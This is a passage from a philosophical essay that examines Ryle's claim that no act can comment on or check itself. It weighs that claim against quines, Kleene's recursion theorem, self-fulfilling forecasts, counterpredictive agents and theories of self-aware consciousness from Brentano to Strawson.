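In *What Can We Learn from the Paradoxes?*, Mackie distinguished the two kinds more exactly. Self-reference is harmless if we can identify the utterance separately and the property in question does not depend on itself. "The sounds I am now producing are faint" meets these conditions, because a listener can judge the faintness without knowing whether the remark is true. The Liar does not, because its truth would have to depend only on its own falsity. Mackie applied the same idea to commands such as "Obey this order", which gives the hearer nothing to do.

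Mackie also considered statements that are only partly about themselves, such as the principle that a person has the right to know what rights he has, including this one. If he has a right to vote, the principle gives him the right to know that he has it, the right to know that he has that right to know, and so on. Each of these rights is complete, but the principle also applies purely to itself, and that strand never ends. Mackie still thought the principle well worth asserting, particularly against illiberal regimes.

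A sweeping comment about oneself can have the same structure. If a witness says, "Everything I have told you today is true, including this," she vouches for each of her earlier statements, but her last two words add nothing that anyone could confirm. Mackie was not writing about Ryle, but this empty part of her statement is the closest parallel in language to the one performance that Ryle thought every commentary leaves out, which is the commentary itself.

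### Popper's reply

Popper's dialogue first appeared in the journal *Mind* in 1954, three years after Ryle's paper. Popper named no opponent in it, but he argued against the view, which he attributed to many philosophers, that a properly constructed statement cannot refer to itself and that this resolves the Liar paradox.

Popper argued first that banning direct self-reference would not prevent paradox, because two assertions can produce one by referring to each other. In his example, Theaetetus asserts that his next assertion will be true, and then asserts that his last one was untrue. If the first assertion is true, so is the second, which makes the first untrue. If the first is untrue, so is the second, which makes the first true. Popper credited this version of the paradox to Langford.

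This counts against a ban on self-reference, but not against the "namely" test. If we ask which assertion Theaetetus means, each answer sends us to the other assertion and then back again. Some paradoxes have no loops at all. Stephen Yablo devised an endless list of sentences, each of which reads "All the later sentences are untrue." Goldstein, in *Fibonacci, Yablo and the Cassationist Approach to Paradox*, holds that every sentence on the list is grammatically perfect but none makes a statement. That is very close to Ryle's verdict on the Liar, and it suggests that the trouble comes from reference that never reaches anything settled, whether or not it is circular.

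Popper's other main argument was that calling the Liar meaningless only brings the paradox back. Let U be the sentence "U is false", and suppose that U is meaningless. Meaningless sentences are neither true nor false, so U is not false. The sentence "U is false" is therefore false. But that sentence is U, and a false sentence must have a meaning, so U is meaningful, which contradicts the supposition.

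Ryle's defenders can reject the step from "it is wrong to call U false" to "the sentence 'U is false' is false". The first may hold without the second, because a sentence that makes no statement makes no false statement. Popper answered people who call such sentences meaningless by arguing that nobody could derive anything from a sentence without understanding it. That is a good answer to someone who thinks the Liar is gibberish, but it is weaker against Ryle, who could agree that every word is intelligible and still ask which statement is supposed to be false.

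Popper also pointed out that a complete ban on self-reference would exclude statements that mathematicians have important uses for. The logician Kurt Gödel had found a way to translate statements about formulas into statements of arithmetic, and some of the translated statements refer to themselves. Popper was right to reject a complete ban, because people refer to their own utterances all the time and often say something true about them.

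### A program that prints itself

Someone might grant all this and still doubt that anything could contain a *complete* description of itself. The description would surely have to include a description of the description, and so on, like the onion-skins of consciousness. Computer programs show that this is a mistake. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes, gives a program in the language Python that prints its own text and nothing else:

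```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line gives the name `s` to a text template for a two-line program. The template has a gap, marked `%r`, and a line break, marked `\n`.

The second line fills the gap in the template with the template itself and prints the result. The mark `%r` makes Python insert the text as a programmer would type it, in quotation marks and with the line break written as `\n`. So the printed text begins with `s = ` followed by the whole template in quotation marks, which is exactly the first line of the program. Python also turns the doubled percent sign in the template into a single one, so the text after the line break is `print(s % s)`, which is exactly the second line.

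The program avoids the regress by using one piece of text twice, once as instructions to follow and once as material to quote. Lecture slides from UMass Amherst do the same in English with the instruction "Print two copies of the following, the second one in quotes", followed by that same instruction in quotation marks. Anyone who obeys it writes out the whole text she was given.

A program can do more with its own text than print it. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result called the second recursion theorem. For any task that a program could carry out when given a program's text and some other input, such as counting the characters in the text or printing it backwards, there is a program that carries out the task on its own text without being given it. In the notation of Ohio State University's *Recursion Theorem* (2018), for every computable function *f* there is a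 number *n* such that φₙ(*j*) = *f*(*n*, *j*) for every input *j*. Here φₙ is the function that program number *n* computes, so the program behaves as though it had received its own number.

The proof in the University of Waterloo notes builds the program from simple parts. Let M be a program that does the task and expects to find a text in front of its input. Let R be a program that finds the text of some program N in front of the input and replaces it with the text of a longer program, "write down the text of N, then run N". The program we want, Q, is "write down the text of 'R then M', then run R, then run M". When Q runs:

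1. It writes the text of "R then M" in front of the input.
2. R replaces this with the text of "write down the text of 'R then M', then run R then M", which is the text of Q.
3. M therefore finds the text of Q in front of the input, and does its task on it.

A complete self-description is therefore possible, but it does not make complete self-assessment possible. The same notes use the theorem to prove this. Suppose a checker could always report correctly whether any given program would accept any given input. Then someone could write a program that obtains its own text, gives it to the checker together with its input, and does the opposite of whatever the checker reports. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist. The checker fails because the program reverses its verdict, not because the program lacks any information about its own text.

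Sentences can also describe themselves correctly, though no theorem guarantees it. "This sentence has thirty-one letters" is true, since its words have 4, 8, 3, 9 and 7 letters. A writer can find the number by counting the letters, putting the result into the sentence and counting again. If she starts with "ten", the sentence has 25 letters. With "twenty-five" it has 32, with "thirty-two" it has 31, and with "thirty-one" it still has 31. A value that a process returns unchanged, as 31 is here, is called a fixed point. If she starts with "thirty" instead, she gets 28, then 33, and "thirty-three" is also correct. But no number works in "This little sentence has ... letters". For example, it has 39 letters with "thirty-eight" and 38 with "thirty-nine".

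### Referring, describing and checking

These examples suggest a distinction between referring to an act, describing it and checking it, which Ryle did not draw in *The Concept of Mind* and Popper did not draw in his dialogue. Referring to an act means only picking it out. Describing it means stating something about it, rightly or wrongly. Checking it here means examining the finished act and reaching a verdict that depends on how it turned out.

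An act can refer to itself and even describe itself correctly, but it cannot check itself. A check needs the finished act as its input, so the act must finish before the check does. An act that checked itself would have to finish before it finished. Loops are impossible for the same reason, since if two acts checked each other, each would have to finish before the other. Both premises Ryle needed are therefore true of checks, and in any finite series of acts, the last one to finish goes unchecked.

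The sentence about thirty-one letters contains the correct result of a count, but it is not an exception, because the writer did the counting, and she counted drafts. Her last count confirmed the number she had already written down, and the sentence would have been just as true if she had guessed. The number of letters belongs to the wording, so she could count them in any copy and rely on the result for all the others. She could not do that with the volume of a whisper. Rehearsing the whisper would give her a good idea of how loud it was going to be, but someone would have to hear it to find out how loud it was.

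People also check what they are doing while they are still doing it. A speaker notices halfway through a sentence that she has used the wrong word, and corrects it before she reaches the end. She has checked a part of the act that was already over. Such checks reduce the unchecked remainder but don't remove it, since the last few words may go wrong too. "The last act but one" is also less definite than it sounds, because the speaker may leave anything from a whole speech to a single word unchecked, depending on what counts as one act.

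Ryle's best examples, the parody and the review, are checks, and his conclusion holds for acts like these. It is too strong for commentary in general, because a comment can refer to itself. The comedian can ridicule her own opening line while she delivers it, but she can't yet joke about the silence that follows. When the diarist writes "and then I wrote this", the sentence truly records that he wrote it. If he smudges the last word as he lifts his pen, he will need another sentence to record that.

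## Predicting one's own next act, and the feeling of freedom

The diarist could not have recorded the smudge before he made it, but he might have predicted it. Ryle then asked why people find it so hard to believe that their own next act is predictable. When they compare their lives to clocks or watercourses, they think it absurd that what they are about to think or do is already fixed. They find this much less absurd about other people, or about what they themselves did yesterday. Ryle thought the "feeling of spontaneity" was closely connected with this reluctance, and he explained it with the argument he had just used about self-commentary.

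Ryle held that predicting an act is itself a higher-order act, which the predictor cannot take into account in making the prediction. But what she does may depend on her state of mind just beforehand, which includes any prediction she has just made, so she has overlooked at least one relevant fact. Suppose a woman predicts, from her history with certain colleagues and a bad night's sleep, that she will lose her temper at a meeting. The prediction puts her on her guard, and she stays calm. If she had foreseen this and predicted that she would stay calm, she might have dropped her guard and lost her temper after all. Ryle compared the predictor to a swimmer trying to overtake the waves he sends ahead of himself. Similarly, he wrote, even the fullest possible advice must leave out how to take that advice, because an adviser cannot give both in the same breath.

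People are seldom surprised by what they do, and Ryle expected their predictions to fail mainly when they try most carefully to foresee their own acts. He did not conclude that human action is unpredictable. His argument allows other people to predict what someone will do, and allows that person to explain it "after the heat of the action".

Leaving a prediction out of its own data matters only if the prediction affects the outcome. Oldenquist (1967), in the encyclopedia article *Self-Prediction*, points out that an astronomer who forecasts a supernova also leaves the forecast out of the data, which does no harm because forecasts have no effect on stars. Many predictions people make about themselves are nearly as safe. A man who has drunk coffee every morning for twenty years can predict that he will drink it tomorrow, and the prediction is unlikely to stop him.

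Oldenquist also sets out an argument that even this man cannot work out from causes what he will decide, however much he knows about his past and the laws of nature. To know that past causes will lead him to decide on coffee, he must know that making the prediction will not lead him to decide against it. If he does know this, his knowing it is a new fact about him that might itself turn him against coffee, so he has to rule that out too, and so on without end. Ryle spoke of one missing fact, but in this version each attempt to supply it creates another. The argument assumes that the man has to deal with each new fact separately, after it has arisen.

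### Calculators that try to predict themselves

In 1950, a year after Ryle's book appeared, Popper made a similar claim about machines in "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics". He was challenging the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could calculate the whole future from them. Popper asked whether anything inside the world could do this, even if physics left nothing to chance. Fink explains in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* that Popper's predictors are physical machines with finite resources that must make predictions to a stated degree of precision.

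Popper argued that no such machine can fully predict its own future states. To predict its state at noon, it has to allow for all the calculating it will do before noon. Its first answer alters its state, so it needs a second answer that allows for the first, and then a third. Svozil notes in *Physical Unknowables* that Popper also discussed Tristram Shandy, who falls further behind with his life story the longer he writes. Popper also gave a logical argument, based on Gödel's proof that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Takács observes in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that this argument works only if Gödel's result applies to physical predictors.

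Popper's conclusion goes further than Ryle's, because it casts doubt on Ryle's assurance that other people can still predict us. In Fink's reconstruction, a machine that cannot predict itself cannot calculate how it will disturb a second machine, so it has to keep the disturbance too small to matter. But a predictor works by amplifying faint signals from whatever it observes. If the second machine is a predictor observing the first, it will amplify the disturbance. A successful predictor of predictors would therefore have to stay outside their society. If the same is true of people, a woman might predict her neighbour's movements from behind a curtain, but two poker players studying each other's faces would find it much harder to predict each other.

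Accounts differ on what Popper thought this meant for determinism. According to Takács, Popper took it to suggest that the universe as a whole is not deterministic. According to *The Open Universe*, a London Review of Books review of the book in which Popper developed these ideas, he argued only that science does not imply that the future already exists, like the unseen frames of a film. He did not think anyone could refute that belief. The argument supports only this more cautious view, since the future may be fixed even if a machine cannot work it out.

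### A forecast that its subject cannot believe

Ryle's predictor and Popper's machine run into difficulty when predicting themselves. The British brain researcher Donald MacKay argued in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (*Mind*, 1960) that a similar difficulty arises when someone else makes the prediction. In a short version of the argument, in *Man as a Mechanism* (1959), he supposed that the brain is entirely mechanical and that a super-scientist can calculate what a man is about to decide. Many people would say that the scientist then knows the truth about the decision before the man makes it. MacKay asked what would happen if the scientist wrote down a description of the man's brain and the man read and believed it.

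If the description concerns the part of the brain that controls breathing, reading it may excite the man and change how fast he breathes. But the scientist can calculate this effect in advance and write down a rate that will be correct once the man has read it. MacKay thought nobody could do the same for the part of the brain that will receive the description. Whatever the scientist writes will change that part's state, so the description will be out of date as soon as the man believes it. MacKay concluded that the decision is "logically indeterminate" for the man making it, even if every onlooker can predict it.

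If MacKay was right, an outsider could have complete knowledge and still be unable to give the man a forecast that he would be correct to accept. Ryle had not argued for this. But MacKay also inferred that the scientist's secret description is not strictly the truth, because the truth is something that anyone would be right to believe. That does not follow. Suppose a note in a locked drawer reads, "Nobody has read this note since it went into the drawer." The note is true until someone reads it, and anyone who reads it and believes it will be mistaken, but that does not make it true for some people and false for others. Fink likewise argues that if an onlooker's prediction is objectively true, then the man simply does not know something that the onlooker knows.

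MacKay's claim about the waiting part of the brain is also less secure than he thought. The scientist can look for a description of that part that will become accurate once the man has read it, rather than describe the part as it is now. Programs that print their own text show that this kind of self-reference need not lead to a regress, though they do not show that a suitable description exists for every brain.

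### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Pollsters face the same problem as the scientist who forecasts a man's breathing. Suppose some voters like to back the winner, so if a pollster announces that a candidate will get a share *p* of the vote, the candidate gets 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The pollster considers announcing 50 per cent, finds that this would produce 55 per cent, and tries again.

| Forecast | Result it would produce |
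|---|---|
| 50% | 55% |
| 55% | 57.5% |
| 57.5% | 58.75% |
| 60% | 60% |

If the forecaster always uses the last result as his next forecast, he halves his error each time but never removes it, much like Ryle's swimmer. He can instead find a forecast that equals its own result by solving *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.6. If he announces 60 per cent, he will persuade exactly enough voters to make the forecast come true. This forecast is a fixed point, like the number in a sentence that correctly states how many letters the sentence contains.

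Repeatedly correcting a forecast can fail to produce a correct one even when one exists. If voters turn against the favourite so strongly that a forecast of *p* produces a result of 1 − *p*, a forecast of 30 per cent produces 70, and a forecast of 70 produces 30. The pollster could alternate between them for ever, although a forecast of 50 per cent would come true.

The economist Herbert Simon proved in a 1954 paper on election forecasts that a correct public forecast always exists if the result varies continuously with the forecast, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the result jump. If a pollster announces that a candidate will get 0 per cent of the vote, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, and if he announces 100 per cent, it cannot be higher. Between these extremes, the result must go from at or above the forecast to at or below it, and without a jump,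 the two must be equal at some point. To find that forecast, the pollster still has to know how voters will react.

Fink makes this kind of reply to both Popper and MacKay. He thinks Popper's reasoning rests on a series of preliminary predictions, each accounting for the effects of the one before, and he suggests that a powerful enough method could solve for the final prediction directly. He admits this is an intuition, not a proof. The same reply answers the regress about the coffee drinker. The pollster uses a rule that covers every forecast he could make, so he doesn't have to make a forecast, investigate its effect, and then investigate the effect of having investigated.

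People can sometimes predict their own acts by allowing for the effect of the prediction. Suppose a novelist has learned that she writes three pages a day plus half the number she has told herself she will write. She can predict six pages and be right. She cannot inspect her finished prediction while she is still making it, but she has allowed for its effect, so Ryle was wrong to infer that she must overlook it. Ryle's adviser can likewise give advice that covers how to take that same advice. A doctor can tell an anxious patient to rest for a week and not to brood over anything she has just told him, including this instruction, though she cannot yet respond to how he actually takes it.

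### Books of life and contrary readers

Many predictions are about whether someone will do a particular thing, rather than about an amount, such as a number of votes or pages. In *Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life*, Goldman (1968) imagined a man reading a book that correctly predicts what he will do. In the passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012), the man remembers that he meant to refute the book by not doing what it lists for a certain time. He thinks the time was 3:19, and since it is now 3:21, he supposes that he has succeeded. He turns to the book to check and reads, "He is reading this sentence." The words are in the entry for 3:21, the one he had meant to refute, and it is still 3:21.

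Goldman wanted to show that determinism could be true even in a world where people read accurate predictions of their own acts. Someone writing a book of predictions about a man's life has to find entries that will still come true after he reads them. "He is reading this sentence" is easy to write, since it is true whenever he reads it. Other entries may come true because he believes them, forgets them, or looks at the wrong line.

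Nobody could write a correct book of this kind for Fred Schmidlap, who appears in Broadview Press' *15.7 Free Will* (2011). Fred reads whether the book predicts that he will wear blue socks and then does the opposite, so either prediction turns out false. Simon's proof does not apply because Fred's response jumps from one extreme to the other. Announcing a probability instead need not solve the problem. If Fred wears blue socks whenever the announced probability of blue is one half or less, and never otherwise, the true probability is always 0 or 1 and never the one he has just read.

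Fred's perversity does not prove that he is free. Oldenquist describes a machine that accepts predictions on punched cards and is built to do whichever of two things the card does not predict. No one would credit it with free will. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light that works in the same way, and notes that a short deterministic program could control it. She also explains how such a box can exist in a deterministic world, where only the whole of the past determines the future. However many facts a predictor inside that world collects, some further fact could change what happens next, and the collected facts cannot guarantee that there are no others.

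A psychologist can still be right about Fred's socks if he doesn't tell Fred his prediction. Rummens and Cuypers (2009) draw a related distinction between an observer outside a deterministic universe, who could in principle predict everything in it, and a predictor inside it, who could not. Takács objects that they fail to consider the case in which the predictor and the agent are the same. This case interested Ryle, and it has its own difficulty because Fred cannot keep his forecast secret from himself. He might turn out to be right if he writes it down and forgets it, but he will act against it while he remembers it.

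### What it costs to foresee a decision

Most people are less contrary than Fred, but the physicist Seth Lloyd used a similar agent to prove a general result about decisions. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) considers "deciders", which take in a problem and work out whether to answer yes or no. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate this process. If deciders have no time limit, no general method can predict whether a given decider will ever reach a decision. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

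Since real deciders often have deadlines, Lloyd also adapted a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. He limits the number of computational steps and counts a failure to answer in time as a no, much as a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain moment will have to fight. If a forecaster could work out, within the same limit, what any decider would answer to any problem, someone could use it to build a contrary decider. Given its own description, this decider would run the forecaster to predict its own answer and then give the opposite one. Reversing an answer takes hardly any time, so it would still meet the deadline.

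The forecaster would be wrong about this decider, so no such forecaster can exist. Any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. Lloyd applies the same reasoning to a decider that answers questions about its own decisions, and concludes, "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself."

Lloyd sometimes claims more than he has proved, as when he writes that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider did. The theorem rules out a quick method that works for every decision, but it allows quick methods for many decisions, including the one in Lloyd's own example. For years he and his wife had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu at length and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible.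 His wife knew exactly what he would order, and she can hardly have simulated his deliberations step by step. Presumably she relied on her memory of his earlier lunches, as he could have done himself.

The theorem does not by itself explain Ryle's contrast between oneself and other people, because it applies to anyone who tries to foresee a decision. But it measures time in steps, not seconds. Someone with a fast enough computer might simulate a woman's decision before she makes it, whereas without help she has only her own brain to run the simulation. So if only a full simulation can predict a decision, other people may be able to foresee it in time even though she cannot.

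### Deliberating and predicting

Lloyd's lunches also raise a difficulty for Ryle's explanation of the feeling of spontaneity. Ryle described an obstacle that people meet when they try to predict their next move. But Lloyd had the feeling while reading a menu, and a prediction based on his previous orders would have been right.

Deliberation is a better explanation of the feeling of freedom. Oldenquist reports an argument, which he finds in Stuart Hampshire and others, that nobody can know what she will decide before she decides it. If she already knows what she will try to do, either she has made up her mind or she believes the matter is not up to her, so she has nothing left to decide. Oldenquist replies that deciding does not give anyone knowledge of the future either, since a person who has decided may falter, change her mind or die before she acts. But someone who is still weighing two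 courses has to treat both as open, whatever the evidence about which she will take. Fink argues that the sense of alternative possibilities comes from this, and that people would have it even if they knew their world was deterministic.

Ryle was therefore right that a person's next act can seem open to her but not to others, and that this does not make it unpredictable. He was wrong to think that she cannot take the effect of her own prediction into account. She can, as the novelist does, but she has to rely on what she already knows about how she reacts. If she has misjudged that, she will find out only after she has made the prediction. If she is determined to defy every yes-or-no prediction she makes about herself, she cannot make a correct one, though a friend who does not tell her his prediction might.

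Ryle also wrote that he could not prepare himself for his next thought. This is too strong for familiar thoughts, since a man can predict that seeing his front door will make him think of his keys. It is much more convincing for new thoughts. Popper argued that nobody can predict actions that will depend on knowledge no one yet has, and the same is true of a single person's discoveries. A mathematician may correctly predict on Wednesday that she will have solved a problem by Friday, but she cannot predict the solution, because if she could write it down on Wednesday, she would already have solved the problem.

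## The rival view that awareness includes itself

Most of the acts discussed so far, such as parodying a note, reviewing a book or forecasting a decision, are things people set out to do, but a person can hear a bell without trying to. Many philosophers have thought that a woman who hears a bell is also aware of hearing it, at that moment and without doing anything further. If they are right, her awareness includes itself, and she doesn't need a second act to be aware of the first. Ryle could then be right that no comment is about itself but wrong that something in her present experience always escapes her awareness.

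Ryle attacked the idea that awareness includes itself, which he called self-luminous consciousness. Defenders of the idea have developed several versions of it, and they disagree about whether such awareness is its own object.

### Brentano's single act with two objects

To avoid a regress, Franz Brentano argued in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) that awareness includes itself. He held that all mental acts are conscious. Suppose a man hears a sound and is conscious of hearing it. If that consciousness is a second act, it must be conscious too, which requires a third act, and so on, as in Ryle's onion-skin regress. Admitting that some mental acts are unconscious would stop the regress, but Brentano thought he could stop it without admitting this.

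Brentano argued that the number of levels depends on whether we count objects or acts. A man who hears a sound is aware of two objects, the sound and his hearing of it, but he performs only one act. The sound is the primary object of that act, and the hearing is its secondary object. Both are present at the same time, but they are not on a par, because we can at least conceive of hearing a sound without being aware of hearing it, whereas being aware of hearing a sound without hearing one would be a contradiction. The man's secondary awareness is of the whole act, including that awareness itself, so he needs no third level.

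Brentano distinguished this secondary awareness from observation. To observe something is to turn to it as one's primary object, and he held that an observation can be directed at another observation but never at itself. The man can observe the sound as he hears it, but he can observe his hearing only later, when he remembers it, and then he is only secondarily aware of the remembering. Brentano therefore accepted something very like penultimacy for observation but denied it for awareness.

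Brentano also criticised an earlier theory that resembles Ryle's retrospection. On his reading, Thomas Aquinas held that the intellect can have only one thought at a time, so consciousness of a thought has to come after it. Brentano objected that people would then be conscious only of their past thoughts, and that the last thought in any series would remain unconscious. He also found it strange that someone could later remember something they hadn't noticed when it was present.

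Yet people do seem to remember things they were not aware of at the time. Ryle mentions people who are surprised to notice that a clock has stopped and know that it was ticking a moment ago, although they think they had not been aware of the ticking. The example fits both accounts equally well, because Brentano could say that they had been faintly aware of the ticking all along, and Ryle could say that their ears and brains had registered it without any awareness.

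### Awareness before reflection

Brentano's student Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology, which studies experience as it is for the person who has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, Husserl maintained that consciousness always appears to itself, and Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought the word "consciousness" had no meaning apart from this self-appearance. Phenomenologists call it pre-reflective self-awareness, because a person has it before she reflects on her experience.

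In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre describes a man counting the cigarettes in a case. His attention is on the cigarettes, but if someone asks what he is doing, he answers at once that he is counting. Sartre concludes that the man must already have been aware of counting, though he had not been thinking about himself.

Ryle relied on much the same fact, but he thought that knowing what one is doing was simply being ready to answer, whereas Sartre thought this readiness needed an explanation. A quick answer does not prove Sartre right, since a woman can give her name at once and nobody supposes she had been conscious of it all morning. Sartre's defenders can reply that she learned her name long ago, while the man is counting now. Ryle would still deny that the man needs a further awareness to be ready to answer.

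The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi, who wrote the encyclopedia entry with Shaun Gallagher, defends Sartre's view that reflection is possible only because a more basic self-awareness is already under way. Zahavi holds that this awareness is part of how a person lives through an experience, and does not involve observing the experience or treating it as an object. His account is therefore compatible with Ryle's premise that no act is its own object. But awareness of a bell does have an object, so Zahavi needs to explain why both should be called "awareness".

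Uriah Kriegel's theory is closer to Brentano's. In *Subjective Consciousness* (2009), Kriegel argues that a mental state is conscious if it represents itself in a suitable way. When someone sees a blue sky, her perception represents the sky and, at the edge of her attention, itself. To explain how, Kriegel proposes that one part of the state directly represents another part and so indirectly represents the whole, much as a picture of the front of a house is a picture of the house.

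On this proposal, no part has to represent itself directly, so Kriegel can accept much of what Ryle claimed and still hold that the whole state represents itself. But there is still something like Ryle's remainder within the state. A picture of the front of a house is a picture of the house, but it does not show the back door. Similarly, the state represents the part that does the representing only as belonging to the whole, and may leave out much that is true of that part. Kriegel can accept this too, because he does not claim that a conscious state describes itself completely.

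### Strawson's argument that all awareness is self-awareness

In *Radical self-awareness* (2010), Galen Strawson replied to Ryle by name. He argued against what he called an ancient view, that a subject cannot be aware of itself as it is in the present moment. Ryle's claim that the "I" is systematically elusive is one version of this view. Others have compared the subject to an eye that cannot see itself or a fingertip that cannot touch itself.

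Strawson uses "subject" in a minimal sense. Wherever there is pain, someone or something feels it, and whatever feels it is the subject. He favours a "thin" conception on which a subject exists only while there is experience, so there is no subject in dreamless sleep, and a new one begins after every break. He says most of his argument would also work for a subject that lasts longer, such as a structure in the brain.

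He distinguishes background self-awareness, which does not involve attending to oneself, from attentive self-awareness, which does. To illustrate the first, he quotes the theologian Bernard Lonergan, who wrote that people watching a parade do not have to slip into it to be present to themselves. Awareness without attention need not be faint. When someone looks up at a clear sky, the sensation of blue fills her experience, yet she is attending to the sky and not to her sensation.

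Strawson argues that background self-awareness is present in all experience. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. All awareness involves awareness of itself.
2. Awareness is a property of a subject.
3. To be aware of a property of something is to be aware of that thing.
4. So a subject that is aware of anything is also aware of itself.

If sea snails are aware of anything, they are therefore aware of themselves. The argument depends almost entirely on its first step, which Strawson traces back through Sartre, Brentano, Locke and Descartes to Aristotle. He finds this step difficult at first but compelling on reflection, and leaves much of its defence for another occasion. He thinks Ryle expressed it well, though "with disparaging intent", by calling consciousness self-luminous.

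The third step is true only in a weak sense. A woman who hears a hoarse voice through a wall is aware of the hoarseness, and so of the person who is hoarse, but she may have no idea who that person is. A subject could likewise be aware of itself without having any idea what it is. The boy in Ryle's chapter asked himself who or what he was. Since a sea snail would also have this kind of self-awareness, having it would not give him the answer.

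### Why self-awareness could not come late

If all awareness involves awareness of itself, as the first step says, Strawson argues that awareness of an experience cannot come slightly after the experience, for example through what Ryle called "swift retrospective heed". Suppose that a woman becomes aware of each moment of her experience a tenth of a second later, and that one night she falls into a dreamless sleep. No experience follows the last tenth of a second before she sleeps, so she never becomes aware of that part. It would be awareness without awareness of itself, which the first step rules out. A shorter delay would only shorten the part she misses. As Strawson points out, if there were any delay, every stream of awareness would have to last for ever to satisfy the first step.

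The reasoning is valid, but Ryle would have rejected the first step. He could say that the woman's last moment before sleep is like the diarist's last entry, which nobody has yet recorded. She could have reported it if someone had woken her in time, but nobody did, and Ryle would not have found this absurd. The argument does more damage to a compromise between the two sides, because anyone who holds that *all* awareness includes itself cannot use quick retrospection to explain how.

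A related objection is that self-awareness has to come late because it depends on brain processes, which take time. Strawson suggests that rejecting present self-awareness for this reason may be like denying that anyone ever experiences pain as it happens. When a man stubs his toe, the signal takes time to reach his brain, and the brain takes time to produce the pain. But once he is in pain, he feels it without further delay. If awareness of an experience is part of the experience in the same way, it involves no further delay either.

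This is a good answer if self-awareness is part of the experience. But if it depends on a separate process that monitors the experience, that process has to receive a signal, which takes time. The speed of neurons therefore does not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether a signal has to travel at all.

### A puzzling thought and a captured hunter

Strawson makes the bolder claim that attentive self-awareness is possible, though exceptional. One of his examples is the thought "this very thought is puzzling". Anyone who has this thought seems to produce a performance that is concerned with itself, which Ryle wrote was impossible. Strawson suggests that a regress begins only if the thinker then checks whether she has succeeded.

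Thoughts can refer to themselves, just as sentences can, so the example counts against Ryle's general claim. But it shows little about how well a person can know a thought by having it. In a later paper, *Self-awareness*, Strawson remarks that all his thoughts of this form have been true so far, and that he looks forward to having one that is not. So he cannot be mistaken about which thought he is referring to, but he can be mistaken in thinking it puzzling. Whether it puzzles him depends on how it strikes him, and he cannot settle that merely by referring to it.

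Ryle said that when a man pursues his own self, his quarry is the hunter. Strawson replies that a hunter can catch himself. A detective with partial amnesia may work out that she committed the crime she is investigating. A man hunting in the dark may track his quarry by satellite, send a silent robot to it, press the "Grab" button, and find that the robot has grabbed him.

Both hunters catch themselves, but Ryle never denied that a person can find out about herself or get hold of herself, and he insisted that she can deal with any of her earlier acts. The detective has solved an earlier crime, but her solving of it is not among the things she has discovered. The robot has seized the man who pressed the button, but not his pressing of it. The examples show that a person can be her own quarry, but they do not refute the claim that an *act* of hunting cannot be its own quarry.

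Strawson imagines a critic who says that thoughts in words cannot make a person aware of herself as the subject of her present experience, or provide a practical way of seeing that such awareness is possible. He agrees, so he turns to meditation for support instead.

### The appeal to meditation

Strawson suggests that if Ryle had tried meditating, even in an amateur "Senior Common Room sort of way", he might have found that attentive self-awareness is not very difficult. The meditator first concentrates on the fact that she is conscious, which stops the usual flow of thoughts, and then lets go. She is then briefly aware only of her own awareness. Strawson, who considers himself incompetent at this, compares it to balancing on a wire. Beginners soon fall off, but they can improve with practice.

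Pain is a more familiar model. Strawson says that he can turn his attention to a headache and then stop being aware of himself as attending to it, so that only the pain is left, in full attention. Something similar happens when a person goes from concentrating on music to being absorbed in it. Strawson says of knowing such a pain that "the having is the knowing", meaning that he does not need to represent the pain to himself or wait to find out about it.

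In Strawson's description, a person remains aware of the headache but loses any sense of attending to it. A follower of Ryle could accept this and still ask what happened to the act of attending. Ryle would have expected it to be missing, since he thought the act of observing was always left out. Strawson's answer depends on a further thesis, that a subject is identical with its awareness. If it is, attentive acquaintance with the pain is already acquaintance with the subject, and nothing has been left out. Someone who does not accept that identity has less reason to find the headache example convincing.

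Ryle would also have objected to calling this knowledge, because having a twinge is not the same as recognising it as guilt or compassion. Strawson thinks this conception of knowledge is too narrow. He argues that every justification has to start from something already taken as given, so some knowledge must come before all justification. That shows that people have to begin somewhere, but it takes more argument to show that they begin with their own experiences and not, for instance, with the tables and chairs they see.

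Meditators' reports do not clearly support either side. Strawson finds broad agreement among meditators about what the state is like and how hard it is to reach, but he notes that they also describe it as selfless, as though there were experience and nobody having it. He can explain this because he holds that the thin subject is nothing over and above the experience. Someone who thinks there is no subject at all could cite the same reports.

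Meditators also have to report the state afterwards, from memory. By Strawson's account, it involves nothing like a statement, so a meditator cannot describe it in words while she is in it. Her report therefore relies on retrospection, which Ryle accepted as a source of self-knowledge, but this does not prove that her awareness was itself a memory.

Strawson admits that each person has to find the evidence for herself and that others cannot check it. He also admits that a critic can always explain the experience as brief moments of Ryle's retrospective heed. He replies that a critic who appeals to heed already assumes that awareness arrives late. That is fair, but Strawson's own description assumes that it does not, and both sides would expect the same reports from a meditator.

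Ryle discussed a similar case, in which a man feels a sudden click of comprehension while following an argument. If he cannot then paraphrase the argument or give an example, he will take back his claim to have understood it, even though he did feel the click. Ryle would presumably have treated a meditator's report the same way, accepting that something striking had happened to her but asking for other grounds before accepting her account of what it was. We know how to test whether someone has understood an argument, but no one has described a comparable test for awareness that includes itself.

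### Whether awareness has itself as an object

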